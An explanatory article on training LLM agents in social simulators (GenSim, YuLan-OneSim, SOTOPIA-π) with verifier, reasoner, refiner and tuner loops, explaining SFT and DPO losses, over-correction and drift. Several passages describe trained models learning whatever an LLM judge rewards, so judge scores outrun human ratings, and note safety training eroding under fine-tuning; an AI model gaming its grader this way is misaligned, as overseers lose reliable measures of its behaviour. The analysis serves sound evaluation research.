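# Verifier, reasoner and refiner loops in simulation, and the risks of training on self-generated corrections

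## How a model can be trained on corrected responses

A social simulation is a computer program in which many simulated individuals, or agents, interact while researchers study the patterns that result. Social scientists have built such programs since the early 1970s, when Thomas Schelling modelled residential segregation. For decades programmers had to write rules for each agent's behaviour, but since 2023 researchers have increasingly used large language models instead. These models, which also power chatbots, generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

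To improve the model during simulation, some of these simulators also score its responses, explain what is wrong with the poor ones, rewrite them, and train the model on the rewrites. Whether this helps depends a lot on who wrote the rewrites and how the training method uses them.

### How a language model plays an agent

In most designs, an agent has a persona (age, occupation, temperament and so on), usually a memory that stores and retrieves past events, and often a planning step, according to the review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025). The simulator in *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides the persona into public attributes, which other agents can see, and private ones.

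In a simulated labour market, a haulage firm might offer a driver's job to an out-of-work welder with no driving licence. The welder consists only of the process that produces its response. The simulator assembles a prompt from the welder's profile, relevant memories and current plan, together with the offer. The backbone model, the language model that produces the agents' responses, continues the text, and the simulator converts the continuation into an action.

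Suppose the welder accepts the job in the continuation. The employer agent closes the vacancy and turns down a qualified applicant. The welder's memory now contains a driving job, and that memory can enter later prompts. Wang, Gao and colleagues built their correction mechanism because early errors like this can "accumulate and amplify" as a simulation runs. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, describe how one agent's output becomes an action, a message or a memory, and so an input for other agents.

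Differences that aren't errors, such as a persona laid out in bullet points instead of prose, spread by the same route, so two runs can diverge without either containing a mistake. Mistakes also don't always matter. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, point out that very crude agents can still produce a realistic collective pattern, as Schelling's did. One bad response may ruin a simulation or have no visible effect on the aggregate result, and reading the response on its own won't show which.

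### Why there is usually no answer key

A program can check an arithmetic answer by comparing it with the right one. The welder's case also has a wrong answer, because the profile rules out driving, but most cases don't. For example, if the welder were offered a badly paid welding job, they might take it or hold out for something better, and real people do both.

Records of real behaviour would help, but Wang and colleagues note that privacy, ethics and scarcity make much social data unavailable. Many researchers instead ask whether the agents seem believable. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites Larooij and Törnberg's review, in which 22 of 35 papers used believability as their main measure.

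Games and markets are partial exceptions because they have explicit payoffs, so a program can compute how well an agent did, although a payoff doesn't reveal what a person would have chosen. Most of the 21 simulation studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed also compared their results with some ground truth, mainly by checking averages. An average can show that a simulated population cooperates too much, but not which of ten thousand responses to rewrite. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* warns against the reverse inference, which treats evidence that single agents work as evidence that the whole simulation does. A loop that scores responses one by one risks this error.

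So the score has to come from judgement, and at the scale of a simulation it often comes from an LLM judge, a language model that can pick the better of two responses or grade a single response against a written rubric. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) cites benchmarks on which these verdicts correlate strongly with human ones. It also lists known biases towards text the judge generated itself, longer text, and whichever response comes first. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that judges' strictness varies when the rubric is vague, and recommends calibrating them against human experts and allowing the verdict "Unknown".

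A biased judge distorts scores in ordinary evaluation, but in a training loop its scores also determine which responses the refiner rewrites. If the judge marks down short replies, the refiner will lengthen them, and the trained model may gradually stop simulating people who say little.

### Four roles and three sources of corrections

The loop has four components. A verifier scores a response, and a reasoner explains in words why the response got that score. If the score falls below a threshold, a refiner rewrites the response using the score and the explanation. A tuner then fine-tunes the backbone model on the collected rewrites, continuing its training on this small new dataset. YuLan-OneSim's version is named VR²T after the components' initials. Below, $p$ is the prompt, $r$ the original response or draft, and $r'$ the rewrite.

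The first three roles existed before the loop. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods that produce a first response, generate feedback on it and refine it, all during inference (while the model is in use). Methods that only prompt the model leave its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed, so a bad correction spoils only one answer, but it can affect every later answer once a tuner trains the model on it.

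Corrections come from three sources:

- The backbone model itself can rewrite its own draft. This is a self-generated correction. It is cheap and available in any quantity, but it brings in no outside knowledge.
- A stronger model can do the rewriting. That can import abilities the backbone model lacks, along with the stronger model's own habits and biases.
- A person can do it. People are slow and expensive, but they have first-hand knowledge of the behaviour that the simulation is supposed to imitate.

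People who train a model on its own rewrites usually hope that recognising a fault is easier than avoiding one. Kamoi and colleagues are sceptical, and consider the feedback step the bottleneck. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) discusses a theoretical account called sharpening, in which self-training makes a model more likely to produce good outputs that it could already produce but seldom did. If that is right, a backbone model that lacks information about how welders look for work won't gain it by rewriting its own responses.

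The term "self-improvement" is a poor guide to where corrections come from. Yang and colleagues apply it even to methods that use a teacher model or an external verifier, so long as the loop runs without continuing human work. In YuLan-OneSim, either a language model or a person can act as verifier, reasoner or refiner, so a person might score the drafts while the backbone model writes the corrections. It therefore helps to ask separately who scored $r$ and who wrote $r'$.

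### A better first answer, or skill at correcting

The same drafts and rewrites can serve two different training goals, which people often confuse because both are called self-correction.

One goal is to improve the model's first answer, so the tuner shows the model the prompt and the rewrite but not the draft. If training works, the welder turns down the driving job in the model's first answer.

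The other goal is to teach the model to correct a draft. The model receives the prompt, a draft and an instruction to revise, and learns to produce the improved version. To teach this skill, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, train on the first and second attempts together. They measure accuracy at each attempt separately, since one can rise without the other. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) notes that pairing wrong answers with corrections teaches revision, whereas ideally a model would get the task right the first time.

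A simulator mostly needs better first answers, because an agent normally acts once and the other agents then respond. A model that got better only at revising would not improve the simulation unless the simulator also asked for a revision at every step, which would require extra model calls.

### The SFT loss

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, a later paper on YuLan-OneSim, write it as

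$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(p,r')}\left[\log \pi_\phi(r' \mid p)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the model's weights and $\pi_\phi$ is the backbone model with those weights (the letter $\pi$ comes from "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the actions). The expression $\pi_\phi(r' \mid p)$ is the probability that the model produces exactly the text $r'$ after the prompt $p$. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in $r'$, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the collected pairs of prompt and rewrite, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The minus sign makes the loss small when the probability is high. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11.

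This formula doesn't include the draft $r$, its score or the explanation, so training gives the model no information about the draft or what was wrong with it. If $r'$ is worse than $r$, SFT still trains the model to imitate it.

To train the model to correct drafts instead, one adds the draft $r$ and an instruction to revise it, $c$, to the context and minimises $-\log \pi_\phi(r' \mid p, r, c)$. The target is still the corrected response $r'$.

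### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the draft as well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it as a shortcut. The older procedure first trains a separate reward model on human comparisons of answers. It then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. DPO pursues the same objective directly from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The formula is easiest to read in two steps. The first defines a log-ratio $g$ for any response $y$ to the prompt:

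$$g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid p)}$$

With the rewrite as the preferred response and the draft as the rejected one, the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(p,r,r')}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(r') - g(r)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The average now runs over triples of prompt, draft and rewrite. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The fraction inside $g$ is a text's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model, so a value of 2 means the text has become twice as likely. The loss uses this fraction for both the rewrite and the draft. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference.

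A small calculation shows how $\beta$ does this. At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the rewrite twice as likely and the draft half as likely. With $\beta = 1$ the loss drops to about 0.22, leaving much less to gain from further changes. With $\beta = 0.1$ the same change lowers the loss only to about 0.63, so training keeps moving the model further from where it started.

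Each DPO update raises the probability of the rewrite and lowers that of the draft. Rafailov and colleagues show that it also gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly when its probabilities are measured relative to the reference model's. The draft appears in the formula only as a response to make less likely, not as an input, so DPO in this form still trains the model towards a better first answer.

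The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the rewrite becomes less likely if the draft's log-ratio falls further. This is a real risk when the two texts share most of their wording.

In the original method, people compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, whereas the loop labels the rewrite as preferred because it is the rewrite. Yang and colleagues class this kind of label as a heuristic based on the prior assumption that refinement improves answers. Neither loss contains a term that checks this assumption.

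Wang and colleagues define the reference model as the model before fine-tuning. When training is repeated over several rounds, that could mean either the original model or the model at the start of the current round. Using the model at the start of each round restrains the change within that round, but leaves no fixed reference to restrain the total change.

### On-policy and off-policy data

Training data is on-policy if the model in its current state generated it, and off-policy otherwise. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, count human demonstrations, a teacher model's outputs and even old outputs of the same model as off-policy. But *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts pairs from a recent checkpoint (a saved earlier state of the model) as on-policy.

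Off-policy data can expose a model to behaviour that it wouldn't reliably produce alone, while on-policy data lets it improve in the situations that its own outputs lead to, including its characteristic mistakes.

Self-generated corrections are hard to classify as on-policy or off-policy. The draft is on-policy when the simulator collects it, but becomes less so as training changes the model. The same model writes the rewrite $r'$, but from a different prompt that includes the draft, the score and the explanation. Strictly, $r'$ is on-policy only if the model would also have written it given $p$ alone, which might almost never happen.

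### Over-correction and drift

Over-correction is a revision that makes an already right or acceptable response worse. It can be counted when there is an answer key. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls a revision that turns a right answer into a wrong one a harmful flip, and the opposite a helpful flip. *CyberCorrect* (2026) calls the same damage overshoot, a term from control theory. Over-correction is harder to spot in a simulation. For example, a curt character's curt reply may get a low score, and the refiner may rewrite it as a courteous paragraph that fits the character less well, though it reads better.

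Drift is gradual, unintended change over rounds of correction or training. A round is one pass of simulating, scoring and correcting, plus fine-tuning if the loop updates the weights. Four kinds of drift matter here, and one can occur without the others.

Drift in meaning is a change in what responses convey while their surface form stays much the same. *SAHOO* (2026) calls this semantic drift. Drift in variety is a narrowing of the range of responses, so that agents with different personas come to talk and act alike. Wu and colleagues describe language models as already tending toward an "average persona". Drift in scoring is a growing gap between the scores and the quality they should measure, either because the judge changes or because the backbone model learns whatever the judge rewards. Drift in safety is a weakening of the behaviour that safety training put in place, such as refusing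 harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on entirely benign data eroded a model's safety training, so training on harmless, polite rewrites could erode it too.

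## The VR²T loop in the simulators GenSim and YuLan-OneSim

In October 2024, several of the researchers who later built YuLan-OneSim released *GenSim* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a simulator with a simpler way of correcting its agents. It runs up to 100,000 agents and comes with three ready-made scenarios: a job market, a recommender system and a group discussion. Users run a simulation for several rounds, stop it, and label some of the agents' actions. They then fine-tune the backbone model on the labels and use the new version in the next simulation.

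In GenSim, a person or OpenAI's GPT-4o labels an action by either scoring or revising it. GenSim uses the scored actions to train the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, in small steps. It uses the revised actions for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

GenSim treats scores and revisions as separate kinds of feedback, and an action may have one without the other. They provide different information. If the welder with no driving licence accepts the driving job and gets a score of 1, PPO makes that acceptance less likely, but the score doesn't show what the welder should have done instead. A revised action shows this, but not how bad the original action was.

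Tang and colleagues treat the choice between GPT-4o and human labellers as a trade-off between cost and closeness to real human behaviour. GenSim took 15,492 seconds, or about 4.3 hours, to run one round of the job market with 100,000 agents. If each agent produced a single action and a person needed ten seconds to score it, one person would need about 278 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, to score the round, so people can only label a sample at that scale.

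### GenSim's test

*GenSim* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes the experiment more fully than the 2024 preprint. The scenario was the job market, and the backbone model was LLaMA3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. Language models supplied all the feedback. GPT-4o then graded how reasonable the agents' actions were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Tang and colleagues first trained for a single round and varied how many actions they labelled. PPO and SFT both raised the grades across sample sizes, and SFT raised them more. They find this unsurprising because a revised action may contain more information than a score. They then ran several rounds, using the model tuned in one round to simulate the next. Both methods did much better than a simulation without correction, and the gains kept growing over the rounds.

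GPT-4o both wrote the actions used to train LLaMA3-8B in the SFT condition and graded the trained model's output, which weakens the comparison between SFT and PPO. LLM judges tend to favour text they generated themselves, so some of SFT's lead could come from LLaMA3-8B imitating GPT-4o's style. PPO also trained the model towards actions that GPT-4o scored highly, but its training data contained only LLaMA3-8B's own wording. A grader from another model family would have made the comparison fairer, and human graders would have been better still.

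The revisions also came from a stronger model. Tang and colleagues call the mechanism self-correcting, which is true of the platform as a whole but not of the backbone model. Their experiment is evidence that LLaMA3-8B can learn from GPT-4o, but only very weak evidence about what happens when a model trains on its own rewrites.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. The cost of human annotation kept them from checking GPT-4o's scores against expert ratings. They worry most about culturally sensitive scenarios, where a language model's values may be off in ways that are hard to notice. They haven't examined how biases affect the way language models find and correct errors, especially in ethical dilemmas or where groups have conflicting interests. They also haven't fully verified that the platform works across different cultures, regional economies and institutions.

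In a job market, these limitations can combine. Whether an unemployed person takes work below their qualifications depends partly on local custom and unemployment benefits. A judge that applied one country's norms would correct agents in every country to fit them, and the grades would rise if the same judge also graded the result.

### YuLan-OneSim and S-Researcher

YuLan-OneSim followed in May 2025. It appeals to social scientists mainly because they don't have to write code. A user describes a scenario in ordinary language, and a language model asks about anything unclear and fills in an ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), a standard form for documenting agent-based models. From this the system builds a behaviour graph. Each node is an action that one type of agent can take, and each arrow is an event through which one action triggers another. In a job market, for example,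 a job seeker's application triggers the employer to screen candidates. The system then generates the program from the graph.

Wang and colleagues supply 50 ready-made scenarios from eight fields of social science. Their 2026 system, S-Researcher, uses YuLan-OneSim as its simulation engine. It designs an experiment to answer the user's question, runs the simulation, analyses the data and writes a report. The user can intervene at each stage.

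The developers' institution, the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin University of China (RUC-GSAI), publishes YuLan-OneSim's online documentation. RUC-GSAI's *Technical Architecture* treats VR²T as a separate subsystem, alongside those for building scenarios, running simulations and automating research.

### The algorithm step by step

One round of the loop, in the notation of Wang and colleagues, runs as follows:

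1. The simulation produces a prompt and a response, $(p, r)$.
2. The verifier scores the response: $s = V(p, r)$.
3. The reasoner writes an explanation of the score: $\xi = R(p, r, s)$.
4. If $s$ is below a threshold $\theta$, which the users set in advance, the refiner writes a corrected response: $r' = F(p, r, s, \xi)$.
5. The system stores the tuple $(p, r, s, r')$.
6. The tuner fine-tunes the backbone model on the stored tuples, with either SFT or DPO.

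In GenSim, a revision could exist without a score, but in YuLan-OneSim the score determines whether the refiner writes a revision, and the explanation guides the rewrite.

The reasoner receives the verifier's score as an input and has to explain it. If the verifier wrongly gives a good response a 2, the reasoner produces a reason for the 2, and the refiner then acts on that reason. A reasoner that assessed the response without the score as an input would be more likely to catch the mistake.

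The refiner receives the explanation, but the tuple doesn't store it. Suppose a researcher finds that in a few hundred tuples, nearly all the rewrites are longer than the drafts. The verifier may have penalised short answers, which would call for a new scoring rubric, or the refiner may be wordy, which would call for a new refiner. The explanations would help to tell which, so they are worth keeping.

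The tuple keeps the score, but neither loss uses it, so a response that just missed the threshold counts as much as one that scored far below it.

The verifier scores the draft $r$ but never the rewrite $r'$, so the rewrite enters the training data even if it would have scored lower. The rewrite also doesn't go back into the running simulation, so the loop can make later rounds more reliable but doesn't repair the round in which the error happened. By the time the refiner has produced a sensible refusal for the welder, the employer agent may already have closed the vacancy.

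### What the threshold lets into the training data

Responses that score at or above the threshold produce no tuple. The training set therefore contains only the model's apparent failures and their replacements, with no examples of what the model already did well. DPO's reference model limits changes to some extent, but the SFT loss has no such limit, so it does not protect good behaviour that the rewrites don't include.

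The threshold also makes the training data very sensitive to the verifier's false alarms. Suppose a simulation produces 1,000 responses, of which 100 are bad. The verifier catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable ones. That gives 80 tuples with a bad draft and 90 with an acceptable draft, so more than half of the "corrections" were unnecessary.

If training works, the share of needless rewrites rises. Suppose only 50 of the next 1,000 responses are bad and the verifier is as accurate as before. Then 40 tuples have a bad draft and 95 an acceptable one, so 70% of the rewrites are needless, up from 53%. Some of those will be harmless. But as the model improves, a loop with a fixed threshold and an imperfect verifier trains more and more on responses that were fine, which strengthens the case for stopping.

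### From one prompt to an SFT item and a DPO pair

The following example is invented. The scores run from 1 to 5, and the threshold is 3.

| Item | Content | In SFT | In DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt $p$ | You are Marek, 44, a welder. You have been out of work for five months and have no driving licence. A haulage firm offers you a job as a delivery driver for 2,100 euros a month, starting on Monday. Decide whether to accept, and give your reason. | Context | Context |
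| Response $r$ | I accept. I need the money and I can start on Monday. | Not used | Rejected response |
| Score $s$ | 1 | Not used | Not used |
| Explanation $\xi$ | The job requires a driving licence, which Marek does not have. The response ignores this. | Not used | Not used |
| Rewrite $r'$ | I can't accept, because I have no driving licence. If you need a welder in your repair shop, I'd like to apply. | Target | Preferred response |

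SFT makes the whole rewrite more likely, including the refiner's natural-sounding question about the repair shop, which has nothing to do with the error. If the refiner often adds such questions, the tuned agents may start asking every employer about other vacancies. In a simulated job market, each enquiry can trigger further actions by employers.

In the DPO pair, the two responses differ in the decision, the reason, the length and whether they include a question about other work. Training on this pair alone can't separate the difference that matters from the others. Many pairs would help, provided the refiner doesn't make the same incidental changes in all of them.

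Marek's case is easy because the draft contradicts his profile. Suppose he is next offered welding work for 1,500 euros, though he used to earn 2,400, and the backbone model responds that he accepts because he has been out of work for so long. If the verifier gives this response a 3, it stays as it is, since only scores below the threshold lead to a rewrite. If the verifier gives it a 2 because Marek didn't negotiate, the refiner has him ask for 1,900 first.

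Both responses are believable, and a person reading the rewrite would probably approve it. But if the refiner makes this change for thousands of job seekers, the tuned agents will hold out for better pay and may stay unemployed longer. A researcher who then used the simulation to study how long people stay unemployed would get results that depend partly on how the verifier scores negotiating.

### What the released software stores and trains

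The documented software is simpler than the algorithm. According to RUC-GSAI's *Data Preparation*, the simulator automatically saves agents' decisions as records with a prompt, an output and, optionally, a reward. The records have no separate field for a rewrite, so one record can't hold a complete VR²T tuple. In one sample record, the prompt is a question about which of three candidates should go on to an interview, given their test scores. The output is candidate A, with a reward of 0.95. The sample is only meant to illustrate the format, but it also shows a difficulty with scoring. The prompt doesn't include the test scores, so no verifier could tell from it whether candidate A was the right choice.

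For SFT, the output field should normally contain an ideal answer, but the automatic collection fills it with the model's own response. Someone has to replace these responses with the rewrites before training. A user who forgot this and ran the tuner in its default mode would train the model to repeat its uncorrected responses.

The tuner in RUC-GSAI's *Tuning Process* has two modes, SFT and PPO, as in GenSim. It doesn't offer DPO, although DPO did much better than SFT when Wang and colleagues tested the loop. According to RUC-GSAI's *Overview*, the reward for PPO can come from human experts or an evaluation model.

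Neither mode changes the backbone model's weights. Training produces a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that the user loads with the model, so the user can easily undo a bad round by leaving its adapter out. RUC-GSAI document separate commands for training and for deploying the tuned model. The training command takes a base model but has no option for an adapter from an earlier round. A user who wants several rounds could train a fresh adapter on the original model each time, using all the data collected so far, or merge each adapter into the model before training the next. With merging, changes from successive rounds accumulate in the weights, which makes drift more likely.

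### Four rounds with two small models

The May 2025 paper that introduced YuLan-OneSim contains no test of the loop. Its four research questions were how good the automatically built scenarios are, whether the simulation results are reliable, whether the simulator is efficient and scalable, and how well its automated researcher works. For reliability, the developers checked that the simulator reproduced a classic theory of how culture spreads, and compared simulated housing prices with Brazilian data. They didn't compare a simulation before and after fine-tuning, which a test of VR²T would require.

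Wang and colleagues ran that comparison for their 2026 paper, using two small backbone models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They fine-tuned each model with SFT or DPO on the loop's corrections over four rounds, and an LLM judge rated the simulation's reliability after each round.

With SFT, the two models' ratings rose steadily, by 3.0% to 3.7%. With DPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rating rose 27.4% and Llama-3.2-1B's rose 19.8%, mostly in the first two or three rounds, and then the ratings levelled off.

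The gap between the methods is wide and appeared in both models, so it is probably not due to chance. In GenSim, SFT beat reinforcement learning, but PPO had only scores to learn from there, while DPO has both the rewrite and the draft. Both results fit the idea that a model learns more from a rewrite than from a score, and more still when the rewrite is contrasted with its own draft. However, nobody has compared all three methods on the same simulation with the same judge, and SFT's weak result here could also reflect training settings that suited DPO better.

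The percentages are relative gains in average rating, so they don't measure the share of errors the loop removed. If a model began with an average rating of 2.5 out of 5, a gain of 27.4% would bring it to about 3.2. That could mean that many terrible responses became mediocre, or that a smaller number became excellent.

The levelling off has several possible causes. The refiner may have run out of improvements it could write, or the judge may have had few higher ratings left to give. Needless rewrites may have taken up a growing share of the training data, as in the calculation above. And if the backbone models wrote their own corrections, one would expect a plateau from sharpening, which can only make a model more consistent at what it could already do. These explanations have different remedies (a stronger refiner, a finer scale, a better verifier, outside information), so it would be useful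 to know which is right.

### Was the judge independent of the verifier?

In GenSim, GPT-4o both provided the feedback and graded the outcome. It is unknown whether one model did both in the 2026 test, because Wang and colleagues name neither the verifier nor the judge. They also don't name the refiner, so the corrections may have been self-generated or may have come from a much stronger model.

DPO trains the backbone model to move away from responses that the verifier rated poorly. If the judge was the same model as the verifier and used a similar rubric, a rise in ratings shows that training improved the kind of score the verifier gives. It doesn't show that the agents behave more like people, because a judge's ratings can differ from human ones. A rise in an independent judge's ratings wouldn't show that either, but it would at least rule out that the model had only learned to score well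 with one judge.

It is also unclear which parts of the loop produced the gains, because Wang and colleagues report no ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) for VR²T. They did run ablations on the part of YuLan-OneSim that writes simulation code, where removing the behaviour graph lowered code quality by 35.8%. A VR²T loop without the reasoner might do just as well, or a strong model might achieve the same by answering the prompts directly, without looking at any drafts.

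The small size of the models also limits how far the result generalizes. A 1-billion-parameter model makes many plain mistakes, such as ignoring a line in the profile, and a verifier finds these most easily. A larger model would make fewer of them, and more of its low scores would concern matters of judgement like Marek's pay. It would probably gain less from correction and face a higher risk of over-correction, though GenSim's improvements with an 8-billion-parameter model suggest that gains aren't confined to the smallest models. Four rounds are also too few to reveal slow changes, particularly when the only measure is an average rating.

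### The comparisons with human data

Human data support S-Researcher in two of its three case studies. In the other, a simulation of cultural exchange, 100 agents on a grid interacted with their neighbours for 100 rounds. Wang and colleagues compared the outcome with a theory by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, not with observations of people. As the theory predicts, neighbours became more alike while distinct cultural groups persisted.

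The second study simulated 221 classrooms with 5,525 student agents, whose profiles came from the China Education Panel Survey. It tested whether a teacher's attention depends mainly on students' ability to express themselves, their grades or their family's status. The simulation based on self-expression matched the survey best, but its rank correlation was only 0.152, compared with 0.122 for grades and 0.113 for family status. A regression on the survey data supported the same ordering much more clearly.

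The third study has the most impressive figure, a correlation of 0.915 between simulated and human results in a public goods game. Each of four players got 10 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6. One player, the leader, went first and contributed 2, 5 or 8 tokens, either by choice or because the rules required it. Wang and colleagues ran these six conditions with simulated followers and with 120 people.

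That correlation compares six conditions, and a high value means that agents generally gave more in the conditions where people gave more. It would stay the same if every agent gave two tokens too many. In the finer analysis, agents matched people less closely. The leader's contribution affected agents more than people (a coefficient of 0.794 against 0.491), and whether the leader had a choice affected them less (0.104 against 0.251). The agents' responses also varied far less than people's.

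None of this counts as evidence for VR²T, because Wang and colleagues don't identify the backbone model in any of the three studies or mention tuning it. The agents may have run on an off-the-shelf model. People evaluated other parts of the platform, including the generated code and the final research reports, but not the tuned agents' responses.

The public goods game would be a good test of the loop because the human results already exist. One could run the six conditions with the same backbone model before and after VR²T and see whether tuning brings the agents' behavior closer to that of the 120 people. If the judge's ratings rose while the agents' sensitivity to the leader's intentions stayed too low, that would be a clear sign that the loop was improving the wrong thing.

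### The case for a "social-science gym"

Wang and colleagues, who developed YuLan-OneSim, argue for correcting agents this way even without an answer key. General-purpose language models have had no special training in social science, and there is too little usable real data to provide it. A simulator can offer practice instead, like a gym in reinforcement learning, which is a set of environments, such as games, where a program acts and receives rewards. Users watch the agents and score and rewrite their responses, passing on what they know about social life to the model. They report more than 100 registered users from over 80 institutions for the online version, so expert feedback could in principle accumulate.

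The argument is good as long as people do the correcting. A labour economist who rewrites Marek's response adds information that the backbone model may have lacked. When language models fill all the roles, no new observation of society enters the loop, however strong those models are. Yet Wang and colleagues present both modes as a gym, and GenSim's test, the only one whose feedback provider is known, used language models throughout. Human correction has the stronger argument behind it but still needs testing.

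Human correction can also make a simulation's results circular, because people who use social simulators usually have theories about the behaviour they are simulating. Suppose a researcher convinced that articulate students get more attention had corrected the teacher agents before the classroom study, marking down every response in which a teacher overlooked a talkative child. The tuned simulation would then have favoured the self-expression hypothesis, and the result would have looked like independent support for it. Correcting a simulated welder who accepts a driving job without a licence is much safer, because economists with different theories of the labour market would agree that this is a mistake.

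## Learning social behaviour from a judge in SOTOPIA-π and Ditto

GenSim and YuLan-OneSim did not collect human ratings of their tuned agents, so it is hard to know how much the judges' higher ratings reflect real improvement. SOTOPIA-π, a 2024 experiment, collected human ratings before and after training. People agreed with the judge that the model had improved, but their ratings rose only a little over half as much as the judge's.

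Ditto, a method from May 2026, follows the same steps as VR²T but doesn't assume that a rewrite is always better than its draft. It still relies on a judge, though, and nobody has checked its results with human raters.

### Two characters with private goals

Both experiments use the simulator from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), in which two agents hold a conversation. Each agent plays a character with a goal that the other agent can't see. In one scenario, a seller has advertised an antique chair for $100. The buyer's goal is to get it for $80, and the seller's is to sell it for $90. The agents alternate for up to 20 turns in total. On each turn, an agent can speak, gesture, do something physical, stay silent or leave.

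There are 90 scenarios and 40 characters. What the characters know about each other depends on their relationship. Friends see everything in each other's profiles except secrets, and strangers see nothing. At the end, a judge scores each agent on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Range | Correlation of GPT-4 with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | How far the agent achieved its goal | 0 to 10 | 0.71 |
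| Financial and material benefits | What it gained or lost | −5 to 5 | 0.62 |
| Relationship | Whether the relationship got better or worse | −5 to 5 | 0.56 |
| Believability | Whether it acted naturally and in character | 0 to 10 | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | Whether it learned something new and important | 0 to 10 | 0.33 |
| Social rules | Whether it broke norms or laws | −10 to 0 | 0.33 |
| Secret | Whether it gave away what it wanted to hide | −10 to 0 | 0.22 |

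The correlations compare GPT-4's scores with paid annotators' scores for the characters that language models played in a sample of 200 conversations. GPT-4 was fairly good at judging whether an agent achieved its goal, but poor at judging whether it had kept a secret. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it usually gave the higher score.

Most of these dimensions measure how well an agent does, whereas a social simulation needs agents that do about as well as people would. Believability comes closest to measuring this, but GPT-4's believability scores barely distinguish people from models. On the 20 hardest tasks, the GPT-4 judge gave GPT-4 agents 9.25 and people 9.10 to 9.15, although the agents used 45.5 words per turn and people used 16.8.

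### SOTOPIA-π and the growing gap between judge and people

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, used GPT-4's goal scores to choose training data for Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. They tried two kinds of training, separately and in sequence:

1. In behaviour cloning, two GPT-4 agents played the characters, GPT-4 scored their conversations, and Mistral-7B learned from the better ones by SFT.
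2. In self-reinforcement, two copies of the model being trained talked to each other. GPT-4 scored these conversations too, and the model learned by SFT from the top 20% for each task.

This loop has a verifier and a tuner but no refiner. GPT-4 gave reasons for its scores, but the training examples didn't include them. Self-reinforcement only selects among responses the model already gives, so it is a fairly pure case of sharpening.

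Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the result by having each agent talk to GPT-3.5 in 14 hard scenarios. Both GPT-4 and people then scored 28 conversations per agent for goal completion.

| Agent | GPT-4's score | Human score | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| After self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| After behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
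| After cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

GPT-4 scored the fully trained model almost as high as GPT-4 itself (5.71 against 5.89), but human raters still put it nearly a full point behind. Training raised the model's score by 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings and by 1.40 in the human ratings.

The correlation also fell, from 0.76 to 0.58, so GPT-4 was worse at telling the trained model's good conversations from its bad ones. Another round of self-reinforcement would depend on that ability.

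Most of the gap appeared with behaviour cloning. GPT-4's own agents had a gap of only 0.64, but theirs should have been the largest if the cause were GPT-4 favouring conversations that sound like GPT-4. Perhaps Mistral-7B learned GPT-4's manner of negotiating more completely than its skill, and GPT-4 gave credit for the manner, though the experiment can't settle whether this happened.

The gap grew on goal completion and knowledge but shrank on believability, from 3.0 points to 1.9, because people had rated the untrained model's believability far lower than GPT-4 had. On the overall score, the plain average of all seven dimensions, it stayed at about 0.85. The training data was chosen based on goal completion, so the judge may lose accuracy mainly on whatever the training optimizes, though the larger gap on knowledge doesn't fit that pattern.

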